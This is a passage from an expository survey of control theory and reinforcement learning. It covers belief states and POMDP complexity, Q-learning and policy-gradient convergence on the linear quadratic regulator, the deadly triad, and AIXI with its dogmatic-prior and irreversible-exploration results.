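Monahan distinguishes POMDPs from problems with unknown transition probabilities, which a separate literature on Bayesian control dealt with. In a POMDP, the controller knows all the probabilities and is unsure only of the present state. But the same method covers both. An unknown probability can be treated as a hidden part of the state that never changes, so the controller can hold a belief about it and update that belief by Bayes' rule.

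The smallest interesting example has two steps and no discounting. At each step the agent picks one of two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.55. The other gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability θ and otherwise gives nothing. The agent doesn't know θ and initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

On average the unknown option pays 0.5, so an agent that looks only at the next payment will choose the safe one, learn nothing, choose it again and collect 1.10. Suppose the agent tries the unknown option first. If it succeeds, which has probability ½, Bayes' rule raises the expected value of θ to 2/3, and the agent should stay with it. If it fails, the expected value drops to 1/3 and the agent should switch to the safe option. The total is

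0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108.

Trying the unknown option lowers the expected reward by 0.05 at the first step and raises it by 0.058 at the second. This gain is the *value of information*, and it exists only because the second choice can depend on the first result. An agent that had to fix both choices in advance would expect a total of 1.05 from trying the unknown option once and 1.00 from trying it twice.

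The reward in this calculation is only money, with no bonus for curiosity. Experimenting has the higher expected reward because the state includes what the agent believes. When a control problem starts from a belief about the environment, the optimal policy already determines when to explore. Kappen's statement that the optimal way to explore an unknown environment is "in general not part of the control problem" is true if the problem starts from a known environment. The same calculation reproduces his observation that looking for a new job makes more sense for the young. With one step left, the unknown option is worth trying only if the safe one pays less than 0.5. This limit rises to 0.556 with two steps, 0.591 with three, and about 0.70 with an endless series and a discount factor of 0.9.

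The policy also determines when to stop experimenting, sometimes in ways that look rash. An agent that has already seen nine successes and nine failures still expects θ to be 0.5, but one more success would raise this only to 11/21, or 0.524, which is less than 0.55. With two steps left, no result could change its second choice, so the experiment has no value. In the original example, an agent that switches after one failure has about a 20% chance of being wrong, the remaining probability that θ exceeds 0.55. An optimal agent can thus permanently abandon the better option, because it maximises expected reward under its beliefs and values information only as far as it increases that reward.

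### What the calculation costs

When the state is visible, the time needed to compute an optimal policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that the finite-horizon POMDP, where the state is hidden, is PSPACE-complete.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, with no limit on time. Solving a POMDP belongs to this class because a computer can examine a huge contingency plan one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each branch. The problem is also complete, which means that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into it. A fast algorithm for POMDPs would therefore give a fast algorithm for everything in PSPACE, including every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are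 quick to check but may be hard to find. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, but few experts expect one.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered a controller that gets no observations. That version is NP-complete, so it is probably easier than the version with observations. A plan without observations is a list of actions short enough to write down and check, whereas a plan with observations needs an entry for everything the controller might see. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, there is most likely no general way to carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while the controller is running.

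Even a nearly optimal policy is hard to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, efficient algorithms either cannot guarantee a result within a fixed factor or a fixed distance of the best, or could do so only if complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different were the same.

The problem is harder for POMDPs with an infinite horizon. Given such a POMDP and a number, it is *undecidable* whether some policy achieves more than that number, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every POMDP, even with unlimited time and memory. Madani, Hanks and Condon first published this result in 1999 and gave the full account in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003).

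Their proof starts from probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and moves between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. No algorithm can always tell whether some string of letters brings a given automaton to an accepting state with more than a given probability. Such an automaton is a POMDP if the letters are actions and the controller observes nothing. The problem is undecidable because probabilities can have any number of digits, so a belief over only a few states can encode a string of any length.

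With discounting, a computer can approximate the best value as closely as anyone likes, given enough time, because distant rewards add so little to the return. For example, if γ = 0.9 and daily rewards are at most 2, everything after the hundredth day adds less than 0.001. However, comparing the best value exactly with a threshold remains undecidable. Without discounting, even approximation can be impossible. Fijalkow's *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* gives short proofs of the theorems behind this, including one by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton that rules out approximation for automata.

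All these theorems concern the hardest cases, so a particular machine may be easy. In 1991, *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* reported that exact methods worked only on the smallest models, but approximate methods were precise enough for some problems of realistic size.

### Controllers that cannot remember or share

Using a belief state also assumes that the controller retains all past observations, or at least the belief that summarises them. Hans Witsenhausen, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, showed that this assumption matters. Many engineers believed that a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise always had a linear optimal control rule. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, noted that the proof covered only a single station with perfect memory, and built a two-step problem without such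 memory in which no linear rule is optimal.

In one version of his problem, a random number x is drawn with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The first station receives x exactly and may shift it, with a penalty of 0.01 times the square of the shift. The second station receives the shifted number plus noise of standard deviation 1 and estimates the shifted number, with a penalty equal to the square of its error. Both stations are designed to minimize the total penalty.

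If the second station also had the first one's measurement, the total cost would be zero, because the first could leave x alone and the second could report it. Without that measurement, the best linear rules have a total cost of 0.99, hardly better than leaving x alone and letting the second station rely on its noisy reading. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first station moves x to +10 if it is positive and to −10 if it is negative, at an average cost of 0.404. With noise of size 1, the second station almost never confuses +10 with −10, so the total cost is also 0.404. Witsenhausen added that this rule is far from optimal and that rounding to more than two levels does better.

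The first station uses the system to send a message to the second. In Feldbaum's problems an action informs the controller that took it, but here it informs another controller, which needs the first station's rule to interpret it. A reading of 7 means "probably +10" if the first station follows the rounding rule and "probably about 7" if it does nothing. The second station's belief therefore depends on the first station's whole rule, including what it prescribes for cases that never arose. A designer has to choose both rules together and cannot solve the problem by working backwards one belief at a time.

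This makes a simple-looking problem very hard. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) reported that nobody had found the optimal rules despite persistent efforts, and proved that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete. Later researchers proved, without relying on any conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for teams that act over many steps on separate observations. Sharing information can help a great deal. Monahan describes work by Hsu and Marcus in which several controllers tell each other everything one period late, which is enough to turn their problem back into a POMDP.

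Witsenhausen said the difficulty would matter in air traffic and space missions, because the stations are far apart and the links between them are slow, noisy and expensive. But his first example was a single controller with limited memory. An operator in the workshop who has forgotten last week's samples is in the same position as the second station, so choosing what to write in the logbook becomes part of the control problem. Every physical controller is in this position to some degree, because its memory is finite and an exact belief can take unlimited digits to write down.

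### How much fits into the state

Adding what the decision maker knows to the state is therefore a good answer to the objection that optimal control cannot account for ignorance. It covers hidden conditions, unknown probabilities and the decision to experiment without changing the objective or the Bellman equation. Powell defines the state variable from the start as whatever the decision maker knows, so laboratory experiments and medical tests become ordinary control problems.

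The answer does need a starting belief, or *prior*, which somebody has to supply. The calculation for the two options relied on treating all values of θ as equally likely, and a different prior would have recommended a different first move. A prior can also leave out the truth. An operator who is certain that the wear probability is either ¼ or ½, when it is really ¾, will become more and more convinced that it is ½, and no amount of data will correct this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. The optimality of the policy is optimality according to the prior. The assumption that the true environment is among those the agent considers is called *realizability*, and it has no counterpart in a workshop where someone has read the manual. (Theorists later tried to get around it with priors over all computable environments.)

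In practice the size of the belief is a more immediate obstacle. In the original workshop, where the machine's state is visible, an operator who doesn't know the wear probability can keep two running counts, one of the days a good machine wore out and one of the days it didn't. But an MDP with 100 states and two actions has 19,800 independent transition probabilities. If all of them are unknown, the belief is a distribution over a space with that many dimensions, and each step leads to a belief the agent has never held before. Treating the belief as the state restores the Markov condition, but these states don't recur, and recurring states made the framework practical.

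In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) sees two basic faults in the classical theory of rational agents. Solving the belief problem exactly takes too much computation, and the agent has to choose its whole policy before the interaction begins. An agent that solves the problem exactly works out in advance what to do after every possible sequence of observations, and from then on learning only moves it from one belief to the next. Ortega found that the approximations then available either worked in narrow domains or, if they aimed to be general, could handle little more than toy problems, although ants and bees find food in complicated terrain with very modest resources.

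## Learning a controller from experience, 1980s to 2018

Computing an exact belief about an unknown environment takes too long, and an agent that instead uses a best guess at the transition probabilities still has to solve an optimal control problem. In the 1980s, researchers drawing partly on theories of animal learning developed *model-free* methods, which avoid both problems. An agent using these methods learns how good its actions are from what happens after it takes them, without estimating the transition probabilities.

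To see how they work, suppose that the workshop's operator can see the machine's condition again but has lost the manual.

### From the Bellman equation to a learning rule

The Bellman equation of a policy makes V(s) equal to the average of R + γV(s′), where R is today's reward and s′ is tomorrow's state. The operator cannot compute this average without the transition probabilities, but every day provides one sample from it. The difference between the sample and the current estimate,

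δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s),

is the *temporal-difference error*. If the estimates are correct, it averages zero. If it is positive, the day went better than expected, so the agent raises V(s) by a fraction α of the error, called the step size. Richard Sutton developed this method in work published in 1984 and 1988. The agent doesn't have to wait for the full return, because V(s′) stands in for everything that happens after tomorrow. Correcting one estimate with the help of another is called *bootstrapping*.

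State values alone don't tell the operator what to do, since working out which action leads to better states requires the transition probabilities again. Christopher Watkins got around this in his 1989 thesis by storing a value for each pair of state and action. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′),

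and the best action in any state is the one with the largest Q\*. Replacing the average with a single sample gives the *Q-learning* rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Suppose all four entries of the operator's table start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. On the first day the operator runs a good machine, receives 2 and finds the machine worn. The error is 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2, so Q(good, run) rises to 1. On the second day the operator repairs the machine. The repair earns nothing, but it leads to a good machine, for which the best entry in the table is now 1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so Q(worn, repair) rises to 0.45, which reflects some of the income the repair makes possible.

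The correct values for a worn machine are 12.41 for repairing it and 12.17 for running it. They differ by only 2%, so many more days pass before the table reliably gives repair the higher value.

### When Q-learning finds the best policy

In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the algorithm's estimates converge to Q\* with probability 1 in a finite MDP under four conditions. The rewards must be bounded, the agent must keep a separate table entry for each state and action, and it must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each entry must also sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum.

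A step size of 1/(n + 1) at an entry's nth update meets the last condition, since ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit and the squares add up to about 0.64. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as necessary from a bad start, and the finite sum of squares makes the random fluctuations die out. A constant step size of ½ would not work, because the latest outcome would always count for half the estimate.

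Watkins and Dayan's proof uses a deck of cards, each recording one day's state, action, reward and next state, with the newest on top. They define an artificial game played with this deck. When the player takes an action, they look down through the deck for cards that record the same action in the same state, and accept each with a probability equal to that day's step size until one is accepted. That card determines the reward and the next state, and play continues with the cards below it. After n days, the learner's table contains exactly the optimal values of the game with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach the environment's optimal values.

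Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. The operator could choose every action at random and still learn the optimal policy. But the guarantee requires the operator to keep trying every action in every state, including pointless repairs of good machines. Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition when outcomes are random.

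Shrinking the step sizes also relies on the environment staying the same. At an entry's thousandth update, a new observation corrects only about a thousandth of the error. If the machine starts to wear out differently, the operator will be very slow to notice.

### Direct adaptive optimal control

Engineers already had a large theory of *adaptive control*, for systems they didn't fully understand. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1992) explained where the new methods fit into it.

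Most adaptive control dealt with tracking problems, in which someone supplies a reference, such as a temperature to hold or a path for a robot arm, and the controller keeps the system close to it. The main concern in tracking is stability. In an optimal control problem, the controller is given a quantity to maximise and has to find a good path itself. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a walking robot, whose designers may be unable to say in advance how each limb should move but can ask it to move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage.

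Adaptive methods can also be *indirect*, estimating a model and computing the controller from it, or *direct*, adjusting the controller without forming a model. An operator using an indirect method would count how often a good machine wears out and solve the Bellman equation again whenever the estimate changed. With 100 states and two actions, one round of value iteration takes 100 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 multiplications, and a solution takes dozens of rounds, while a Q-learning update compares two numbers and changes one. The few existing adaptive methods for optimal control were almost all indirect, so Sutton and colleagues presented reinforcement learning as a direct alternative that required little computation.

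Their argument is about computation, and they accepted that it is weak for linear problems, where designing a controller from a model is easy. They also treated the two approaches as compatible. Sutton's Dyna architecture learned a model and applied the same learning rule to real experience and to experience generated by the model. Watkins and Dayan noted that an agent that endlessly replayed its stored experiences would end up with the same actions as one that solved an estimated model.

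The distinction between tracking and optimising helps explain a much later result. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), a controller trained by reinforcement learning flew a real racing drone at up to 108 km/h and outperformed optimal control. The study found that the advantage came from a better objective, not from better optimisation. The learned controller could maximise progress through the gates directly, without a reference trajectory. In the vocabulary of 1992, it was solving an optimal control problem, while its competitor was partly solving a tracking problem.

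### Adjusting the policy itself

An agent can also do without values. A *policy gradient* method writes the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters θ and changes them in the direction that raises the expected return. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning one complete sequence of states and actions, with probability p(τ) and return G(τ). The expected return is J(θ) = Σ p(τ)G(τ). Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

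∇J = Σ G(τ)∇p(τ) = Σ p(τ)G(τ)∇log p(τ) = E[G(τ)∇log p(τ)].

The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ and drop out of the gradient, which leaves

∇J = E[G(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π is the policy and the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by running its policy, recording its actions and return, and averaging over many runs. The basic algorithm of this kind is called REINFORCE, and its relatives later became standard for training language models.

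The estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. Suppose an operator repairs a worn machine with probability q, currently ½, and the return is exactly 12.41 after a repair and 12.17 otherwise. The true gradient with respect to q is the difference, 0.24. But a single trial gives an estimate of 12.41/0.5 = 24.82 after a repair and −12.17/0.5 = −24.34 otherwise. About 10,000 trials must be averaged before the typical error is as small as the gradient itself.

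Subtracting a *baseline* from the return makes the estimates vary much less from trial to trial. With a baseline of 12.29, halfway between the two returns, every trial gives an estimate of 0.24. The baseline doesn't change the average of the estimates, because the two terms it adds to that average cancel.

The same calculation shows that the reward's units and zero point affect learning even when they don't change the best policy. Recht gives an extreme case in which subtracting one million from rewards between 0 and 1 makes the basic algorithm a million times slower.

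### Tests on a problem with a known answer

The linear quadratic regulator is a useful test for learning methods because the Riccati equation gives the best controller exactly. Bradtke (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, simulated a flexible beam with 20 state variables and one point where the controller could push. Q is quadratic in such problems, and here it had 231 unknown coefficients. Bradtke's program estimated them from 500 steps under the current controller, switched to the controller that minimised the estimated cost, and repeated. After eight rounds, or 4,000 steps, the controller was so close to the optimum that only the computer's rounding errors prevented further improvement. This method is Howard's policy iteration without a model, and it provably converges if the first controller stabilises the system, the program explores enough, and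 it waits long enough between controller updates.

Bradtke also applied Watkins's rule, which is meant to learn Q\* directly, to the vehicle problem from the regulator example, with x′ = x + u, a cost of x² + u² and a discount factor of 0.9. The equation the rule is meant to solve has two solutions. One gives the best control, u = −0.59x. The other gives u = 1.7x, which makes the deviation 2.7 times larger at every step, and the program converged to this solution if it started close enough. The second solution comes from the negative root of the Riccati equation, which anyone solving the problem by hand would discard, but the learning rule has no such check. The guarantee for tables therefore didn't carry over to a fitted function, even one of exactly the right form.

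It seemed that policy gradient methods might get stuck before reaching the optimum, because the problem isn't convex. If the state has three or more variables, two gains may each stabilise the system while their average does not. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proved that these methods still reach the optimum. A controller's excess cost is at most a constant times the squared length of the gradient, so the gradient can vanish only at an optimum. A version that estimates the gradient from simulations also converges, and the number of simulations grows polynomially with the size and difficulty of the problem.

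Their proof requires a starting controller with a finite cost. For the vehicle without discounting, the rule u = −kx has a cost of (1 + k²)/(k(2 − k)) from x = 1. The cost is 1.618 at the best gain, k = 0.618, and about 24 at k = 1.9. It is infinite for k ≥ 2, because each correction overshoots by at least the size of the deviation it corrects, so a learner that starts at k = 2.5 has no slope to follow.

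Later analyses need much less data. *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Li and Xie, 2026) lists results in which the data needed for an error of ε fell from about 1/ε⁵ to about 1/ε. Halving the error takes twice as much data under the recent bounds, compared with 32 times as much under the earlier one. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) removes the need to start from a stabilising controller, with a data requirement of about 1/ε².

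A method that converges may still be a poor choice if another needs much less data. Recht compared several methods on two regulator problems. In the first, the controller had to move a mass to a target without using much force, in simulations of ten steps. The second was an idealised data centre with three heat sources that warmed each other and would heat up without limit if they weren't cooled.

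| Method | Moving a mass | Cooling three heat sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a model and treat it as true | Nearly optimal after 10 samples | Often failed to stabilise the system |
| Fit a model and allow for its error | Not reported | Stabilised the system much more reliably |
| Policy iteration with an estimated Q | Nearly optimal after 10 samples | Worse than random search |
| Random search over gains | Needed many times more samples | Far behind the model-based methods |
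| Policy gradient | Needed thousands of times more samples | Far behind the model-based methods |

The controller for the mass had only two parameters, yet Recht couldn't get policy gradient to converge without a baseline and a more elaborate step-size rule. In the cooling problem, the model-free methods did badly even with ten times the data.

Recht's explanation is that each step of experience provides as many equations about the model as there are state variables, but only one equation about Q. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, quantified the gap for a simple family of regulators. With ten state variables, ten controls and ten time steps, and ignoring constants, their formulas imply that policy gradient has 10,000 times the error of the model-based method for the same amount of data. A baseline equal to the true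 value function reduces the factor to 100, and the best baseline they studied reduces it to 10. However, computing either baseline exactly requires the model, which policy gradient is supposed to do without.

These results don't refute the 1992 argument, which was about computation per step and explicitly excluded linear problems. They also come from a setting that favours models, because the true system and the fitted model are both linear. A walking robot is much harder to model, because the forces on it change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. Recht and two colleagues found that random search over simple linear policies matched the best reported results on a popular set of simulated walking tasks. But of 100 runs on the humanoid task, almost a quarter were slow to learn, and some produced peculiar gaits. Recht suspected that the policies were exploiting approximations in the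 simulator more than learning to walk.

### When the state doesn't fit in a table

In a game like backgammon, nobody knows the shape of the value function in advance, so the agent has to estimate it with a formula or a neural network that has far fewer parameters than there are states. Updating the estimated value of one state then changes the estimates for others. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 1992 that nobody knew whether the convergence guarantees still held in this case, even when the estimates were linear in the parameters.

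They don't hold in general. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose the agent estimates the values as θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2. Setting θ to 0 would give the correct values. But if θ is 1, an update at state 1 has an error of 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 and raises θ. The estimate for state 2 then rises twice as much as the estimate for state 1, so the next error at state 1 is larger.

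Updates at state 2 pull θ back towards zero, but only weakly. An agent that learned from states as it visited them would spend nearly all its time in state 2 and would eventually learn the right answer. If it instead learned equally often from stored examples of both states, θ would grow without limit.

Leemon Baird published a similar counterexample for Q-learning in 1995. Sutton and Barto later attributed such failures to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which they called the *deadly triad*. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of these are safe together, which helps explain the success of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. It used a neural network and bootstrapping but learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating.

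The deep Q-network, known for learning to play Atari games, combines all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the network's success to two additions that made learning stable enough in practice. The network learns from randomly chosen past experiences, and it computes its targets with an older copy of itself, so the targets don't move with every update.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) proved in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* that Q-learning with linear estimates stays bounded, without either of the deep Q-network's additions, if the agent chooses its actions in a suitably random way that depends on its current estimates. However, their theorem only places the parameters in a bounded region, and the resulting policy could still be bad. With a table, the estimates converge to the optimum. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes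 Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood.

The name "model-free" is therefore slightly misleading because, as Recht points out, choosing a form for Q is also a modelling assumption. Bradtke's method worked on the beam because the form he assumed for Q was exactly right.

### Stability and safety while learning

A control engineer cares about how the system behaves during learning as well as how good the final controller is. A learner that has to try every action in every state will sometimes let the servers overheat, and a gradient step that is slightly too large can make a stable controller unstable. Recht considered this risk more serious than the amount of data the methods need, and concluded from the cooling problem that model-free methods "fail to be safe".

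One reply is that the difficulty comes from ignorance and would affect any method. Sutton and colleagues, like Watkins and Dayan, held that any algorithm that solved the problem would have to keep trying all actions. Recht's own results give the reply some support, since the method that treated its fitted model as true also produced unstable controllers. If the model underestimated how fast a heat source warmed up, the source could appear to cool by itself, and the controller would then use too little electricity to cool it. But the reply holds only for a learner that must reach the optimum. The method that allowed for errors in its model performed slightly worse but was much more likely to produce a stable controller, a trade most engineers would accept.

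Another reply is that better algorithms can make learning safe. Li and Xie proved that their policy gradient method keeps every controller along the way stable with high probability, and that making a failure much less likely requires only a little more data. This answers the complaint for linear systems when engineers already have a stabilising controller. For harder systems, Recht favoured combining the two traditions. In one project he described, a radio-controlled car used a model to plan a short distance ahead and learned values for everything beyond. Each plan had to end in a state that the car had already visited safely. After a few laps, the car drove better than a human operator.

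Most of these experiments also let the learner start again. In episodic reinforcement learning, a failed attempt wastes only some simulation time. Adaptive control in the strict sense has one continuous run, so the controller has to perform while it learns, and every mistake counts against its performance. Recht judged this much harder, and in 2018 he knew of no method, even for the linear quadratic regulator, that was both efficient to run and optimal in cost.

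## Universal agents and agents inside their environment, from 2000

The Bayesian controllers of the 1960s could learn about an unknown environment, but only after someone had listed the possible environments and given each a probability. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a single list for all problems, containing every environment that a computer program could simulate. Ray Solomonoff had used this list in the 1960s to predict sequences. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined it with the maximisation of expected reward. The resulting agent, now called AIXI, does not need the Markov state, known model or fixed dynamics that controllers usually require.

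### A prior over every program

AIXI bases each action on its whole history. If its life lasts m steps, its action at step k is

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W,

where W is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that print the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when they are given the actions a₁ … aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is one hypothesis about the environment. The programs run on a universal computer, one that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple hypotheses start with more weight than complicated ones. If programs of 10 and 13 bits both reproduce the history so far, the shorter one has 8 times the weight of the longer one. If the next observation contradicts the shorter program, that program drops out of the sum. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs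 in this way. A mixture of deterministic programs can represent a random environment, so random environments need no separate treatment.

The bracket contains the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Each Σ in front of it averages over what the environment may do next, and each "max" chooses the best action in reply. This is Bellman's optimality equation written out in full, with the history as the state.

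In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but says it is more a definition than an algorithm. Nobody can run it, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a program will ever print its next output. Hutter also built a version that considers only programs of limited length and running time. It is computable but still hopeless in practice, because there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. A much rougher approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

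### What realizability guarantees

AIXI's accuracy as a predictor depends on realizability, meaning that the true environment is on the agent's list of hypotheses. If that environment has prior weight w, the agent's mixture of hypotheses gives any sequence of observations at least w times its true probability. The mixture's total log loss, in bits, therefore exceeds that of a predictor who knows the true environment by at most log₂(1/w). For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the excess is at most 1,000 bits however long the agent runs, so its predictions must eventually become almost as good as the informed predictor's.

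Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress that this argument needs few other assumptions. The environment may keep changing and never return to an earlier state. AIXI's prior would also have helped the operator who had ruled out the true wear probability, since a short program can produce that probability.

However, the guarantee covers only the agent's beliefs about the consequences of actions it takes, not of actions it avoids.

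### Dogmatic priors

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used this gap to show that a bad prior can fix AIXI's behaviour forever. They start with any computable policy, such as "always run the machine", and any universal prior. They then add an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward after a single deviation, an outcome they call "hell".

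Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the new prior gives the hell environment a weight of ½ and multiplies all the old weights by 0.005. While the agent keeps to the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights, and the agent stays 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. Even if deviating earned the maximum reward forever in the other 1% of cases, it would be worth less than 0.01. The agent will therefore keep to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.01.

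An operator with this prior would never repair a worn machine. Running it yields half the maximum reward every day, far above 0.01, and the operator's predictions about running it would all be correct. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent rewarded for predicting bits. Its dogmatic policy gets only every third bit right, and the agent keeps to it even though random guessing would get half right.

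For prediction, the new prior hardly differs from the old one, because multiplying the old weights by 0.005 adds less than eight bits to the bound on the agent's total loss. A predictor soon recovers from a poor prior because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas a controller sees only the results of the actions it took.

The result also undermined the claims that AIXI was optimal. One claim relied on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average return over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. AIXI scores highest if the measure and the agent use the same prior. But whichever universal prior AIXI uses, it scores close to zero when the measure uses certain others, and under some universal priors "do nothing" is almost the most intelligent policy. Another claim was that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment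 and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy. Wherever another policy departs from a given one, some environment gives the maximum reward for ever to agents that follow the given policy at that point and no reward to the rest.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to classes of environments that don't contain the agent's own mixture. But an agent that cares only about its next reward isn't deterred by a threat of hell, and in MDPs where every state can be reached from every other, a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon keeps growing approaches the optimum.

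Nobody has found a principled way to exclude these priors, although it is fair to object that they are contrived and that a sensible designer would not choose one. Leike and Hutter mention an attempt to define a "natural" universal computer by averaging over how easily computers simulate each other, which failed because the average doesn't exist. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as completely and essentially uniquely defined, but in 2015 he and Leike called it a relative theory that depends on the choice of computer. I think the later description is right, because the theory reduced the designer's choice of a prior to the choice of a reference machine, and that choice can still determine how the agent behaves.

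### Mistakes that cannot be undone

More exploration would correct a dogmatic agent, but it can also do permanent damage. For example, a new machine might have two unmarked switches, one that starts it, after which it earns a reward of 1 a day forever, and one that destroys it. If a learner presses the left switch with probability p and the right with probability 1 − p, its chance of destroying the machine is p if the left switch is the destructive one and 1 − p if the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best possible return is 10, but in that case the learner can expect at most 5. No learning method can avoid this, because the learner finds out which switch is destructive only after pressing one. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't cover such cases, because it requires every action to be tried endlessly in every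 state, which is impossible if the learner can't get back from some states.

Theorists therefore tried a weaker standard, *asymptotic optimality*. An agent meets it if, in the long run, it does as well as the best policy would from the agent's own situation. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of universal agents, explains that this standard is too weak because once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy does equally badly, so the agent counts as optimal.

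Meeting the standard is also dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents that meet it must "try everything" repeatedly. Such an agent will therefore eventually either cause any given event, including its own destruction, or lose the ability to cause it, which the paper calls incapacitation. The main theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a situation so close to perfect that it could safely stop exploring. Leike and Hutter add that one agent known to meet a weak form of the standard has to take exploratory actions that it expects will drastically reduce its reward.

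*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gets better results by letting the learner decline to act. Declining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 and can give an arbitrarily large negative reward. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. A cautious one can bring its average regret per round down to zero if the situations it faces are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of features describing a situation grows, and no algorithm can achieve it if every situation is far from anything familiar.

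*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the agent a mentor instead. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Its average regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero, even in MDPs with irreversible actions. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Both methods depend on knowledge the agent could not have gained safely by itself, either that doing nothing is harmless or that the mentor is competent.

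### Agents that are missing from their own hypotheses

Realizability fails for AIXI when its environment contains a second AIXI. The agent's list covers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that, so an environment that includes another AIXI isn't on the list, and the two agents have no guarantee of ever learning to predict each other.

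Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose player 1 adds player 2's policy to its list of hypotheses. This changes player 1's beliefs and its best policy. Player 2 must now add this new policy to its own list, which changes player 2's policy in turn. The players need a list that already contains the best policies of agents who use that list.

*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, make such a list possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult about questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T prints 1 greater than q?", where T may itself consult the same oracle. For example, T could ask whether it will print 1 with a probability above ½, and then do the opposite. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would answer yes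 and T would print 0. If it were below ½, the oracle would answer no and T would print 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly ½. This is consistent because the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. It answers yes half the time, so T prints 1 half the time.

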